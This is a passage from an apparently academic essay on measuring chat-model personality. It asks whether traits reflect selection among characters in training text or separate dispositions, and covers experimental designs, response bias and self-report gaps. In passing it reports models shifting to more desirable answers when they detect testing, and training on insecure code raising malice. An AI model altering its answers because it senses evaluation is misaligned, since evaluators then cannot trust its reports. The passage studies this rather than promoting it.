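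The same numbers predict off-target shifts. Suppose a developer's intervention favours characters according to how warm they are, multiplying each weight by 1 + ε(X_c − X̄), where X is warmth and ε is the strength of the push. The new weights still add up to 1. Average warmth rises by ε times the variance of warmth, and the average of any other trait, Y, changes by ε times its covariance with warmth. Dividing one change by the other removes ε:

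(change in Y) / (change in X) = cov(X, Y) / var(X)

This is the slope of the ordinary regression line that predicts Y from X. In the original example, the slope is 2.5 / 3 = 0.83 when warmth predicts honesty and −1 / 3 = −0.33 when warmth predicts diligence.

We can check this by setting ε to one third, which raises average warmth from 4 to 5. The schemer's weight drops to zero, the professional's rises to two thirds and the slacker's to one third. The developer wanted a warmer model, but average honesty also rises, from 3.5 to 4.33, and average diligence falls from 4 to 3.67.

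A tester should calculate the slopes from the characters' averages rather than from single answers. With the within-character variation added above, a regression on single answers would give a slope of only 0.625 for honesty. Changing the weights would still move the averages in a ratio of 0.83, because the extra variation is unrelated to which character is speaking.

The slopes also apply only if the intervention favours warmth alone. If the developer's examples show someone who is both warm and careful, they favour the professional over both the slacker and the schemer, and all three traits rise. Two training sets meant to increase warmth could therefore have different side effects.

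The slopes also depend on the starting weights, even when the three characters stay the same. A chat model mostly plays the Assistant, so a more realistic weighting might give the professional 90 per cent and the other two characters 5 per cent each. The slopes on warmth are then 0.97 for honesty and −0.05 for diligence, so a small loss of warmth would bring an almost equal loss of honesty and hardly any change in diligence.

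### The predictions, and what the rival view allows

The selection view makes four predictions:

- Correlations between traits follow the co-occurrence of those traits among characters in text.
- The correlations change with the set of characters that the tester samples.
- They shrink when the tester holds the character fixed.
- Off-target shifts follow the slopes.

Geng and colleagues compared how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the 2,000 fictional characters with how similar the corresponding two directions are inside the model. Over nearly 74,000 pairs, the two measures correlated at 0.77. Near-synonyms explain little of this, because the correlation was still 0.71 without pairs of scales that people treat as almost interchangeable.

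However, Geng and colleagues' prompts could have contributed to the match. To get "cunning" behaviour, for instance, they asked the model to be Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones*, who is known for being cunning. Two scales that share example characters may get similar directions for that reason alone. On the 220 scales where they could compare prompts, leaving out the names lowered the match from 0.78 to 0.64, which is still substantial. They also note that they did not test whether the model uses this structure when it answers.

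If a model selects a character, its traits should correlate as they do among characters in text, who may differ from real people. *PERSONA* (2026) reports that a model's directions for "outgoing" and "careless" were similar (+0.64), as were those for "calm" and "dependable" (+0.75). The paper attributes these links to cultural stereotypes in the training text. On the selection view, a model that becomes more outgoing should also become more careless if the stereotype is common enough, whether or not it is true.

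Character selection also predicts that the traits in a single model's profile should fit together, because they belong to one character. Prama, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models*, asked 22 models to rate themselves on 464 scales, each in a separate request so that one answer could not influence the next. The closed models' ratings closely followed the pattern among fictional characters, and their nearest matches included Data, the android in *Star Trek*. The open models' ratings were noisier and sometimes contradictory. But developers try to make their models competent, obedient and kind, so a coherent profile could also come from training several separate traits.

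The separate-traits view is compatible with a model's trait correlations matching those in its training text, because a model could learn distinct dispositions from text and also learn that they often occur together. But the view does not require this match, so a model whose trait correlations looked nothing like those in its training text would be a problem only for the selection view.

Under both views, correlations depend on the sample. Among the eleven heroes and villains above, agreeableness and conscientiousness correlate at 0.58, but leaving out Lord Voldemort reduces this to 0.20. The selection view explains more than the other only if profiles from one study can be used to predict the correlations in another study with a different mix of characters.

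Shrinking correlations also fit both views. A prompt to play a villain might lower warmth and honesty as two separate dispositions, and nothing would then make them vary together among answers to that one prompt. But the separate-traits view doesn't require the correlation to shrink. If warmth and honesty were separate but both depended on how friendly the user is, they could still vary together within one character. Covariances alone also can't settle whether the hidden cause is a set of classes or a set of factors, since the two kinds of model imply equivalent decompositions, as *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile* (2011) notes.

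Off-target shifts, meaning changes in traits that an intervention was not meant to change, are the best evidence for distinguishing the two views. If traits are separate, these shifts could come from imprecise interventions, but they should then differ between methods and shrink as methods become more precise. On the selection view, methods that favour the same trait and start from the same weights should produce the same shifts. The refinement version of that view allows some variation between methods, because training can also alter the character itself.

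Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, tested slopes of this kind. They told three chat models to act as someone high or low in one of six traits, gave them a 100-item questionnaire, and divided the change in each other trait by the change in the target. They compared these ratios with regression slopes from 25,914 people using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of slopes have the same pattern, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity was about 0.55 in all three models for "low" prompts, but −0.29, −0.11 and roughly zero for "high" prompts.

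This result counts against the expectation that models shift as people vary. It counts less against the selection view, which predicts that slopes depend on the starting character. If the Assistant already scores near the top of a trait, a "high" prompt has little room to raise the score and may bring out an exaggerated character instead. Llama 3.1 8B's conscientiousness score barely changed when the model was told to be highly conscientious, and Feng and colleagues had to leave that case out because dividing by such a small change would be meaningless. Small denominators cannot explain the whole difference between "high" and "low" prompts, though, because a check that avoided the division found the same gap.

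Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, changed models' traits by adding steering vectors to their internal activity. A steering vector is a direction that strengthens or weakens a behaviour. In 10 of 13 models, agreeableness and conscientiousness moved together, as they tend to in people. Only one model showed the expected opposition between neuroticism and conscientiousness, and none matched the full human pattern. These results show whether traits moved in the same direction, but not how far each moved, since two scores can correlate almost perfectly as the steering gets stronger even if one of them barely changes. Like Feng and colleagues, Blas and colleagues took their standard from human psychology. Testing the selection view requires a different standard, which is how much one trait changes with another among the characters in a model's training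 text, starting from the Assistant.

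## What would count as evidence for separate traits?

A few adjustable traits can produce any correlations that a cast of characters can. So even if a tester found the same correlations between traits in a model's scores as among the characters in its training text, that would not show that the model selects characters.

### Why correlations are not enough

A hypothetical model plays two characters equally often, and a tester scores its answers for kindness, honesty and patience from 0 to 10. One character averages 6.5 on all three traits and the other 3.5, so each is 1.5 points from the overall average of 5. Single answers vary around the character's average with a variance of 1, independently for each trait. The covariance of any two traits is then 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, the variance of each trait is 2.25 + 1 = 3.25, and the correlation between any two traits is 2.25 / 3.25 = 0.69.

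A second model replaces the characters with one continuous factor, f, which we can call goodwill, with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Each trait score is 5 + 1.5f, plus random variation with a variance of 1. The covariances are again 2.25 and the correlations 0.69. The results match because the first model uses the same equation, with f limited to +1 or −1. The covariances depend on the variance of f, which is 1 in both models, and not on whether f is continuous or has only two values.

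The same substitution works with more characters, and in general K characters can replace K − 1 factors. Suppose a model has two unrelated factors, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which most researchers would report as two separate traits. Three equally common characters can replace these factors if the characters' positions on the two factors are (1.41, 0), (−0.71, 1.22) and (−0.71, −1.22), the corners of an equilateral triangle. The averages are still 0, the variances 1 and the covariance 0, so the trait correlations don't change.

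Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, credit this result to a 1987 book by David Bartholomew and to Molenaar and von Eye's *On the Arbitrary Nature of Latent Variables* (1994). They apply it to the Big Five, five broad factors widely used to describe personality. Covariances alone could not distinguish the five factors from six types of people. A researcher who ran a factor analysis on data from six types would probably get a well-fitting five-factor solution, and nothing in the output would reveal the mistake.

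### What the shape of the scores adds

The individual scores contain more information than their correlations. In the example, the tester could average the three trait scores for each answer and draw a histogram. If there are two characters, the averages cluster around 3.5 and 6.5, and only 4 per cent fall between 4.5 and 5.5. If goodwill and the random variation both follow a bell curve, 24 per cent fall in that range. A few hundred answers would be enough to distinguish the two cases.

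Characters are harder to distinguish as separate humps in the scores when they are more alike. Two equally common characters with bell-shaped scores produce two humps only if their averages are more than two within-character standard deviations apart. With thousands of characters, the humps can merge into a distribution as smooth as one produced by a factor.

Even when no humps are visible, software can compare the two kinds of model by finding the version of each that makes the observed scores most probable. *On the relation between the linear factor model and the latent profile* shows that the two are generally not equivalent under this method. If one bell-shaped factor produced the scores, a model with two bell-shaped classes gets the variances right but underestimates the covariances. This is roughly because all the covariance in the class model comes from the distance between the classes.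 Placing them far enough apart to match the covariances would create a dip in the middle that the data do not have, so the best fit puts them closer together. A tester who finds that the two-class model underestimates the covariances has a reason to doubt it.

However, a model with several classes can fit the scores well even when there is only one skewed factor, because several bell curves added together can approximate almost any lopsided distribution. Scores from chat models are likely to be lopsided, because the Assistant is usually near the top of the scale for traits such as kindness. And if a judge gives almost every answer 0, 50 or 100, the scores will form three clumps regardless of what happens inside the language model.

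### Is every combination of traits a character?

A more basic objection is that if pretraining has supplied a character for every combination of traits, no experiment, however good its statistics, could show whether a prompt chooses a character or sets separate traits. With ten traits, each either high or low, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 characters. A prompt that picks out the kind, dishonest, hard-working one (and so on through all ten traits) would do exactly what a prompt that set ten separate traits would do, so the two views would describe the same behaviour in different words.

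This objection is hard to dismiss because of how researchers define characters. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* (2026), a persona is a text, such as a first-person life story, that conditions the model towards a specific character. *R²A* (2026) divides a model's behaviour into "persona selection", which picks a continuous hidden state, and "persona realization", which turns that state into actions. If the hidden state has one coordinate for each trait, picking the state and setting the traits are the same operation. Even Marks and colleagues use both descriptions. They write that training on insecure code raises the weight of certain hypotheses about who the Assistant is, and also that it "upweights" traits such as malice.

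*The Assistant Axis* (2026) contains one map built from 275 roles, such as analyst, ghost and bohemian, and another built from 240 traits, such as dramatic and acerbic. Since a map can be built from either, a map built from roles doesn't show that the model chooses among roles.

Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, help by separating two hypotheses. The first is that directions for different traits together make up a space, in which any profile is a point. The second is that this space has stable regions, to which a model tends to return. They use the word "persona" only for a stable profile that can be recognised again in other contexts, and they allow that many of the characters a model can play may not qualify. A space without stable regions is like a flat table, where a marble stays wherever someone puts it, while a space with them is like a tray with hollows, where the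 marble rolls into the nearest one. If there are stable regions, predicting which profile a model will settle into requires knowing where those regions are, as well as the model's current trait scores.

The dispute is therefore empirical only if some combinations of traits are unavailable, hard to produce or unstable. No prompt or training can produce an unavailable combination, even though each trait can change on its own. An unstable combination appears when the tester asks for it but shifts to a more common profile as the conversation goes on.

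On the selection view, rarer combinations of traits should take more training examples to produce, as Bayes' rule illustrates. Suppose a kind liar starts with a thousandth of the weight of the kind, honest Assistant, and each training example is twice as likely to come from the liar as from the Assistant. The liar then catches up after ten examples, since 2¹⁰ is just over 1,000. A character who starts with a tenth of the Assistant's weight needs four. Real training does not follow Bayes' rule this exactly, but the same pattern should hold. On the separate-traits view, a combination should take about as many examples as moving each trait by itself, however rare the combination is in text.

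If testers searched thoroughly and found no combinations of traits that were difficult to produce, the separate-traits view would be the better description, because ten two-way settings are simpler than a list of 1,024 characters. The selection view justifies its added complexity only if it predicts which combinations will be difficult.

### Moving one trait without another

An intervention that lowers honesty but not kindness is weaker evidence that the traits are separate than it looks, because kindness may be harder to change. For example, a model might have a single hidden dial from good to bad, where a slight turn lowers honesty but only a large turn lowers kindness. A tester who turned the dial slightly would wrongly conclude that the two traits are separate.

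If a second intervention lowers kindness and leaves honesty alone, a single dial of this kind can't explain both results. Together, the two results are called a double dissociation. If traits are separate, testers should find one for most pairs of traits once their interventions are precise enough.

The selection view rules out double dissociations only if all the characters lie on one line from good to bad. A model that can play a warm flatterer and a blunt critic can produce a perfect double dissociation by switching characters. Switching to the flatterer lowers honesty but not kindness, and switching to the critic does the reverse. The tester therefore also needs to score bystander traits, which neither intervention targets. A model that has switched to the flatterer should also give more compliments and concede arguments more often. If honesty falls while twenty bystander traits stay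 the same, including those typical of flatterers, there is no sign of a new character.

It takes many answers to show that an intervention left a trait unchanged. Suppose kindness scores run from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 20. With 50 independent answers before the intervention and 50 after, the margin of error on the change is about 8 points, so a real fall of 6 could go undetected. With 800 answers each, the margin is about 2 points. A score already close to 0 or 100 can also stay the same because the scale leaves little room for it to fall or rise further.

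### Asking for unusual combinations

A tester can also ask one model equally often for each combination of two traits: kind and honest, kind and dishonest, cold and honest, cold and dishonest. The requested levels of kindness and honesty are then uncorrelated, so any correlation in the scores must come from the model, the wording of the prompts or the measurement. Under the separate-traits view, there should be almost no correlation. Under the selection view, the correlations found in text should reappear in the scores, and the combinations rarest in text should fall furthest short of the requested levels.

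Testers have to measure how rare a combination of traits is, because intuition can mislead. Flatterers, people who tell white lies and doctors who hide bad news are all examples of "kind but dishonest", a combination that sounds odd at first. *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement* uses survey-style probabilities to measure rarity. It calls a stance incongruous if it is unlikely given the persona's background but is still the persona's real view. Its example is a climate activist who opposes phasing out coal because of worries about grid stability.

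The prompt has to state both of the traits that seem to clash. If the life story in this example mentioned only the activism, supporting the phase-out would be a sensible guess, and that answer wouldn't show whether the model could play the unusual activist.

Researchers may also accidentally remove the most informative cases. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 2,000 personas by sampling combinations of 26 attributes, then checked each by hand for completeness and consistency and excluded 856. Such a check is reasonable for simulating a population, but it may remove the odd combinations needed to test whether traits are separate.

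A model can fail to produce a combination of traits for reasons other than rarity. Developers train chat models not to lie, and that training may keep a model from playing a kind liar. Testing harmless pairs, such as formal but playful, helps to separate the effect of training from that of rarity. A pair may also score low because both traits started low. Zeng and colleagues strengthened 171 pairs of traits inside a model and added the two scores for each pair. Pairs of traits that the model showed by default averaged 172 out of 200, while pairs that it showed only when steered averaged 71. The tester should therefore compare how far the traits move together with how far each moves alone.

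### Why differences between individuals may not exist within one

The tests so far compare different characters or different versions of a model. A pattern found this way may not hold within a single character or version. For example, people who exercise more tend to have a slower pulse, but everyone's pulse rises during exercise.

A factor that describes how people differ may not correspond to a mechanism in any of them. Borsboom and colleagues illustrate this with an intelligence test. Einstein may score higher than John because Einstein is more intelligent, but this explains the difference between two people, not how Einstein answers a question. He continues the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 by trying out some rules, noticing that each number is the sum of the previous two, and writing 13, and intelligence is not one of these steps.

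They also cite simulations in which each simulated person had a different structure, with one factor for some people, two for others, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone's scores at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted extremely well, even though it was wrong for most individuals.

Real groups can differ in this way too. Von Eye, Wiedermann and von Weber (2023), in *Latent Variables Analysis in Person-Oriented Research*, reanalysed answers from 266 people in Mexico about a government programme that supplied milk. Among those who lived near a distribution post, ratings of ease of use grouped with ratings of efficiency. Among those who lived further away, ease of use was only weakly related to either of the two factors. An analysis of all 266 people together would hide this difference. Von Eye and colleagues recommend analysing one person at a time where there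 are enough observations, at least 50 to 100 for a factor analysis. In another study, one man answered questions about drinking, stress, mood and health on 750 consecutive days, so each day can serve as a case.

In language models, a kindness factor found across 56 models, or across 1,000 characters, may not exist as something adjustable inside one model playing one character. Beckmann and Butlin show that philosophers disagree about whether the individual is the model, the model as it runs in one conversation, or a character. A tester can avoid choosing by repeating the analysis at each level.

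Language models are also easier to test repeatedly than people are. According to Borsboom and colleagues, nobody can check whether a statistical model of a population also holds for each person, because that would mean asking the same person the same question many times and wiping their memory in between. With a language model, researchers can ask the question each time in a new conversation that contains nothing from the earlier ones.

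### Holding the character fixed

On the selection view, most of the correlation between two traits should disappear when every answer comes from the same character, but this result is also compatible with the separate-traits view. The tester can learn more by comparing the remaining correlation across characters. If kindness and honesty are dispositions of the model, they should be related in much the same way whichever character it plays. The relation seems to come from the character if the two traits rise together in the shop assistant but one rises as the other falls in the diplomat.

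Correlations can also shrink because the scores have become less reliable. When the character hardly varies, random noise makes up more of the remaining variation. Suppose the true correlation within a character is 0.6, but only 30 per cent of the variation in each score is real. The observed correlation will be 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the tester may conclude that the traits are almost unrelated. Scoring each answer twice shows how much of the noise comes from the judge, and repeating the same situation shows how much comes from randomness in the model's wording.

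A fixed prompt doesn't guarantee a fixed character either. Kang and colleagues' point about short descriptions applies here, since a model told to play a "shy accountant" may play a different one in every run. A long, specific life story helps, but it can't specify every detail of the character.

A related test is whether a trait score still predicts behaviour once the tester knows which character is speaking. In *A conceptual and psychometric framework for distinguishing categories and dimensions*, De Boeck, Wilson and Acton (2005) argue that a category-like structure requires members of a category to be alike and categories to differ in kind, while a dimension-like structure requires members to vary and categories to differ in amount. So if runs of one character still differ in honesty, and the difference carries over to new situations, honesty looks more like a dimension.

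In practice, the tester could run each character 100 times, stop each conversation halfway, and make two copies of it. One copy gets an honesty questionnaire and the other gets a chance to cover up a mistake. The tester then fits

b = α_c + βs + error

where b is the behaviour, s is the questionnaire score, and α_c is the average behaviour of character c. The strict form of the selection view expects β to be close to zero, because the score adds nothing once α_c is known. The separate-traits view expects it to be clearly above zero. The two copies matter because a model that has just called itself honest may act honestly merely to stay consistent with the text so far.

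A positive β could also mean that the label was too coarse. If half the runs produced a devout accountant and half an unscrupulous one, the score would predict behaviour by indicating which accountant the model was playing. Bystander traits can again help test for this, since two different accountants should differ in other traits besides honesty.

The tester can also reverse the comparison and check whether the character's identity helps predict behaviour once all the trait scores are known. If it does, behaviour may depend on the character as a whole, or the tester may have left out a trait.

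### Clumps and gradual changes

If a model has favourite characters, its scores should gather around them even when the prompts vary smoothly. Xiao and colleagues measure this with the Hopkins statistic. It compares the distance from random points in the space of possible answers to the nearest persona (u) with the distance from one persona to its nearest neighbour (v), each added up over many points:

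H = Σu / (Σu + Σv)

If random points are typically 3 units from the nearest persona and the personas are 1 unit from each other, H is 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75. Scores spread evenly at random give an H of about 0.5, and tight clusters give one close to 1. On a personality questionnaire, H was 0.57 for people and higher for all but one of the tested models.

H can be high for reasons other than the presence of several characters. One dense cloud in the middle of an otherwise empty space also raises H, so the tester should compare the result with simulated scores that have the same averages and correlations but no classes. The prompts used by Xiao and colleagues assigned each persona a low, neutral or high level of each trait, which could alone divide the answers into groups. Response bias is another cause. One of their models used only the ratings 1, 3 and 5, and chose 3 for 84 per cent of its answers.

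A more direct test changes the prompt from one character to another in small steps. Suppose the shop's chatbot moves from the Adviser, who admits faults 90 per cent of the time and offers refunds 80 per cent of the time, to the Salesman, who admits faults 20 per cent of the time and offers refunds 30 per cent of the time. If each step only changes the mixture of these two characters, both rates must move the same fraction of the way from the Adviser's figures to the Salesman's. Halfway, both would be 55 per cent. If the chatbot admits faults 34 per cent of the time (80 per cent of the way) but still offers refunds 65 per cent of the time (30 per cent of the way), no mixture of the two characters can explain its behaviour.

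Under the separate-traits view, the habits can change at different steps. They can also do so under the selection view if a third character appears partway through, but that character should then have recognisable traits of its own. The tester should also look at single conversations, because a chatbot that is always moderately honest can have the same average score as one that is the Adviser in half its conversations and the Salesman in the other half.

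### Comparing side effects with text

The remaining test compares off-target shifts with how often the traits occur together in text. To make the test fair, the tester has to calculate the expected shifts before intervening, and then try several methods of intervention. The selection view predicts that the off-target shifts will agree across methods.

The main risk is mistaking shared meaning for shared character. "Kind" and "considerate" go together in stories, in judges' minds and in almost any training examples, so a match between them shows very little. Pairs are informative when their meanings are unrelated but text links them through a familiar type of person, such as using old-fashioned bird names and giving an outdated number of US states. Ratings of fictional characters are also only a stand-in for the training text, which includes far more forum posts and manuals than stories about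 film heroes.

### A worked design

One experiment could combine several of these tests. It would use a single chat model and three traits: kindness, honesty and diligence. Each trait can be high or low, which gives eight combinations. For each combination, writers would invent 12 characters with different jobs and backgrounds, 96 in total, and describe each in about 300 words.

The characters should be new, because a famous name may activate whatever a model has already learned about that character, which can differ from model to model (*Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, 2026). That study chose 50 existing characters that were spread widely across personality space rather than clustered around common archetypes. Here, the eight trait combinations provide that spread. Before the model sees the descriptions, human readers rate them for all three traits, and the writers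 revise any whose ratings don't match the intended traits. Otherwise, an "honest but cold" character might score as warm because the writer made them likeable. Existing ratings of fictional characters provide an estimate of how common each combination is.

Each character then takes part in 50 conversations, made up of ten situations with five fresh runs each, for a total of 4,800. In every situation, a colleague asks the character to check a document that contains planted mistakes, one of them the character's own. The three scores come from different sources, to limit halo effects:

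- Diligence is the percentage of the colleague's mistakes that the character finds, which a program can count.
- Honesty is the percentage of conversations in which the character admits its own mistake when asked.
- Kindness is a rating from 0 to 100 by two judge models from different developers, who see the reply with any admission removed. People rate a sample as a check.

In separate conversations, each character also answers a 30-item questionnaire, with half the items reversed so that a habit of agreeing with everything cancels out. The two methods may legitimately disagree because, as the same study notes, people's self-reports tend to capture inner states better, while observers are better at judging visible behaviour.

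The table gives invented results for kindness and honesty, averaged over both levels of diligence.

| Requested character | If traits are separate | If characters are selected |
|---|---|---|
| **Kind and honest** | kindness 85, honesty 85 | kindness 85, honesty 85 |
| **Kind but dishonest** | kindness 85, honesty 25 | kindness 70, honesty 50 |
| **Cold but honest** | kindness 25, honesty 85 | kindness 45, honesty 70 |
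| **Cold and dishonest** | kindness 25, honesty 25 | kindness 25, honesty 25 |
| **Correlation across the four rows** | 0 | 0.75 |

In the right-hand column, asking for honesty raises kindness by 17.5 points on average, although the tester requested the two traits independently. The experiment could easily detect a shift this large. If kindness varies with a standard deviation of 20 between answers and 8 between characters with the same requested levels, the margin of error is about 3.4 points. Halving the number of characters and doubling the conversations with each would raise the margin to 4.7 points, so adding characters improves precision more than adding conversations.

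Measuring diligence as well tests whether the link between kindness and honesty comes from text. Suppose the fiction ratings link kindness with honesty but neither of them with diligence. The selection view then predicts that asking for honesty will raise kindness and leave diligence almost unchanged. If all three traits rise together, the model or the descriptions may be sorting characters into good and bad. If asking for any one of the three changes neither the other two nor the bystander traits, the result favours separate traits.

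In a follow-up, the tester could continue some of the conversations for 30 exchanges on neutral subjects and then score the characters again. If the selection view is right, the kind liars should drift towards a more common profile faster than characters with common combinations do. The tester could also fine-tune copies of the model on 10, 50, 250 and 1,000 examples and record how many examples each combination needs. If rare combinations need no more examples than changing each trait separately would suggest, and last as long as common ones, the selection view would have no advantage over a list of adjustable traits, at least for these three traits.

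## When models differ in their scores, do they differ in character, in traits or in answering habits?

Researchers usually compare trait scores by giving the same questionnaire to many chat models, each in its default state. If one model scores higher than another for agreeableness, it may be playing a different version of the Assistant, it may have a stronger disposition to be agreeable, or it may tend to choose high numbers whatever the question.

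### Telling a trait from an answering habit

Meyer and colleagues tested 56 chat models for this third possibility, a response bias. They used 29 instruments, each a scale or task that measures one trait. Five come from a 300-item Big Five questionnaire. The other 24 measure willingness to take risks, some by asking about it and some by offering choices between gambles.

Their method relies on items that point in opposite directions. Agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a neuroticism score, so this is a forward-keyed item. Agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers the score, so this one is reverse-keyed. An anxious respondent agrees with the first and disagrees with the second, while a respondent who favours high numbers agrees with both. Meyer's team write each answer as:

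x_ij = m + k_j(θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

Here x_ij is respondent i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the respondent's level of the trait, b_i is the response bias, and ε_ij is random noise. The key, k_j, is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reverse item.

Suppose a model has a neuroticism of 4 on a five-point scale, whose midpoint is 3, and a bias of 0.5 towards high numbers. Ignoring noise, it answers forward items with 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 and reverse items with 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5. A tester can recover both the trait and the bias from these answers. Half the gap between them is 1, so the trait is 1 point above the midpoint. Their average is 3.5, which is 0.5 above the midpoint, so the bias is 0.5.

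Across many respondents, differences in the trait push the forward and reverse averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias push them in the same direction. Let θ′ and b′ be a respondent's distances from the average trait and the average bias. The covariance of the forward and reverse averages is then the average of (b′ + θ′)(b′ − θ′), which equals b′² − θ′². In other words:

cov(forward, reverse) = σ_b² − σ_θ²

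where σ_b² is the variance of the bias and σ_θ² the variance of the trait. If the correlation is negative, respondents differ more in the trait than in bias. If it is positive, they differ more in bias.

For each of the Big Five, the correlation was between −0.69 and −0.82 among people and between +0.61 and +0.81 among models. If trait and bias are unrelated across respondents and noise is negligible, the share of the variance that comes from bias is (1 + ρ) / 2, where ρ is the correlation. For neuroticism, ρ was 0.68 in models and −0.82 in people, so bias accounted for 84 per cent of the variance between models and 9 per cent of the variance between people. Across all five traits, its share was 81 to 90 per cent for models and 9 to 16 per cent for people.

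Five of the 56 models malfunctioned, giving the same number for every item, but the correlations stayed positive without them, at 0.55 to 0.74. Among the 46 open models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, the larger ones were slightly less biased, but the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, although their forward and reverse averages still correlated positively.

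Some models lean towards high numbers and others towards low ones, so the selection view can't explain the bias in general by attributing it to a yes-man character who agrees with everything. The bias also appears in choices between gambles, where a model may choose option B both when B is the risky gamble and when it is the safe one. A preference for the letter B is hard to see as part of anyone's character or as a disposition to take risks.

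### How bias can create or hide a link between traits

Suppose that a share p of a scale's items are reverse-keyed. The tester flips the answers to these items before averaging, which also flips the sign of the bias in them. The trait score is then:

T = θ + (1 − 2p)b

The bias cancels out only if p is one half, meaning that the scale is balanced. If a model has the same bias on two scales, and trait and bias are unrelated, the covariance of the two trait scores is:

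cov(T₁, T₂) = cov(θ₁, θ₂) + (1 − 2p₁)(1 − 2p₂)σ_b²

The table applies this to an invented group of models, leaving out noise. Each trait has a variance of 1 and the bias has a variance of 4, so bias makes up 80 per cent of the total variance, close to the lowest share that Meyer and colleagues found.

| Items on the two scales | Observed correlation if the traits are unrelated | Observed correlation if the traits correlate at 0.60 |
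|---|---|---|
| **Both all forward** | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| **One all forward, one all reverse** | −0.80 | −0.68 |
| **One all forward, one balanced** | 0.00 | 0.27 |
| **Both balanced** | 0.00 | 0.60 |

A researcher who uses only forward-keyed items would find a strong general factor even if the traits were unrelated, and might attribute it to a choice of character. If one scale is forward-keyed and the other is balanced, a real correlation of 0.60 shrinks to 0.27, and the researcher might conclude that the traits are nearly separate. Questionnaire correlations therefore support neither view unless the researcher has checked how the items are keyed.

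Real instruments show the same problem. Across the 29 instruments, Meyer and colleagues found that items correlated less with one another when more of them were reverse-keyed, and this relationship was stronger for models (r = −0.95) than for people (r = −0.41). When nearly all the items were forward-keyed, models' answers to different items correlated at 0.61 on average, and Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure of reliability, reached 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the correlations between items fell to about zero. The high alphas, which would normally suggest a well-measured trait, therefore came mostly from an answering habit.

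Chat models could still have traits, because bias can dominate the differences between models when they hardly differ in the trait. If every developer trained its model to be equally honest, for example, honesty would contribute nothing to those differences, however honest the models were. But most models scored near the midpoint on these five scales, so there is little sign of a strong shared disposition. The items may also fit chat models poorly, since liking parties means little for them.

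### Answers that look good

Balanced scales do not remove social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A model that has learned to describe itself favourably will agree that it keeps its cool and disagree that it worries, just as a calm model would. In the equation above, this tendency changes θ rather than b, so Meyer and colleagues count it as part of the trait.

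*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes a 2024 finding by Salecha and colleagues. As models answered more items in a row, their scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait by up to 1.2 standard deviations, apparently because the models could tell from the run of questions that they were being tested. More capable models shifted further. Meyer's team removed that clue in their main analysis by putting each item in a new conversation, but a single item can still make the desirable answer obvious.

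In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) found that the original human items did not describe language models well enough, but that adapted items could. They then gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Four of the five traits practically merged into one, with correlations of at least 0.92, which means that any two of them shared about 85 per cent or more of their variance. Comparisons between base models and their instruction-tuned versions suggested that tuning moves the scores towards socially desirable traits.

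A choice between two characters, such as a favourable version of the Assistant and a less favourable one, could produce a general factor like this. But so could a habit of favourable self-description. There was also not much variation to explain, because differences between models made up only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. (That figure isn't comparable with the 81 to 90 per cent above, which is a share of the differences between models alone.)

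### A questionnaire written for chat models

If human questionnaires are the problem, one about how chat models behave might work better. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours such as refusing harmless requests or giving more background than the user asked for. Of these, 240 were statements to agree or disagree with, and 60 described a situation and offered four possible responses. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a new conversation.

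A factor analysis of the 240 statements produced five factors, based on 100 of the items:

- *Responsiveness* covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- *Deference* covers staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- *Guardedness* covers caution and refusing ambiguous requests.
- *Boldness* covers original, confident and opinionated answers.
- *Verbosity* covers disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help.

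Contreras found the factors in half of the runs and recovered nearly the same ones from the other half. When any one developer's models were left out, at least 90 per cent of the items stayed on their original factor. The match between halves shows that these models describe themselves consistently, but both halves come from the same 25 models, and another 25 might produce different factors. Choosing five factors was also partly a matter of judgement, because a standard statistical rule would have given 19, most of them small.

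Responsiveness is a broad "good assistant" factor, with items from 11 of the 12 types of behaviour that the questionnaire was meant to cover. Guardedness, or caution, looks like a trait separate from this general character in the estimated factors, but not in the scores that a tester would use. The guardedness factor was almost unrelated to the other four, with correlations no larger than 0.09. But when Contreras averaged the items to give each model a score, guardedness and deference correlated at −0.64. With 25 models, the 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.83 to −0.33, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

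To compare these self-reports with behaviour, Contreras sent each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and collected 2,500 replies. Three judge models rated all the replies for the five traits, and 151 people rated 300 of them. The people and the judges agreed moderately well about which models showed more of each trait, with an average correlation of 0.51. But the models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.18).

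Noise in the human ratings can't fully explain such a low figure, because ratings that noisy could still have produced correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but even its interval included zero. Models that described themselves as wordy wrote hardly more words than the others (0.12).

The gap between self-reports and human ratings is clearest for guardedness. The people and the judges agreed on this trait more than on any other (0.63), so the models evidently differed in ways that observers could see. Yet self-reported guardedness correlated −0.14 with the human ratings. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

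The self-reports using statements and those using situations were meant to measure the same behaviours, but models' scores on the two formats correlated at −0.07 on average. The scores therefore fail Campbell and Fiske's first check, that two measures of the same trait should agree.

### What stable self-descriptions measure

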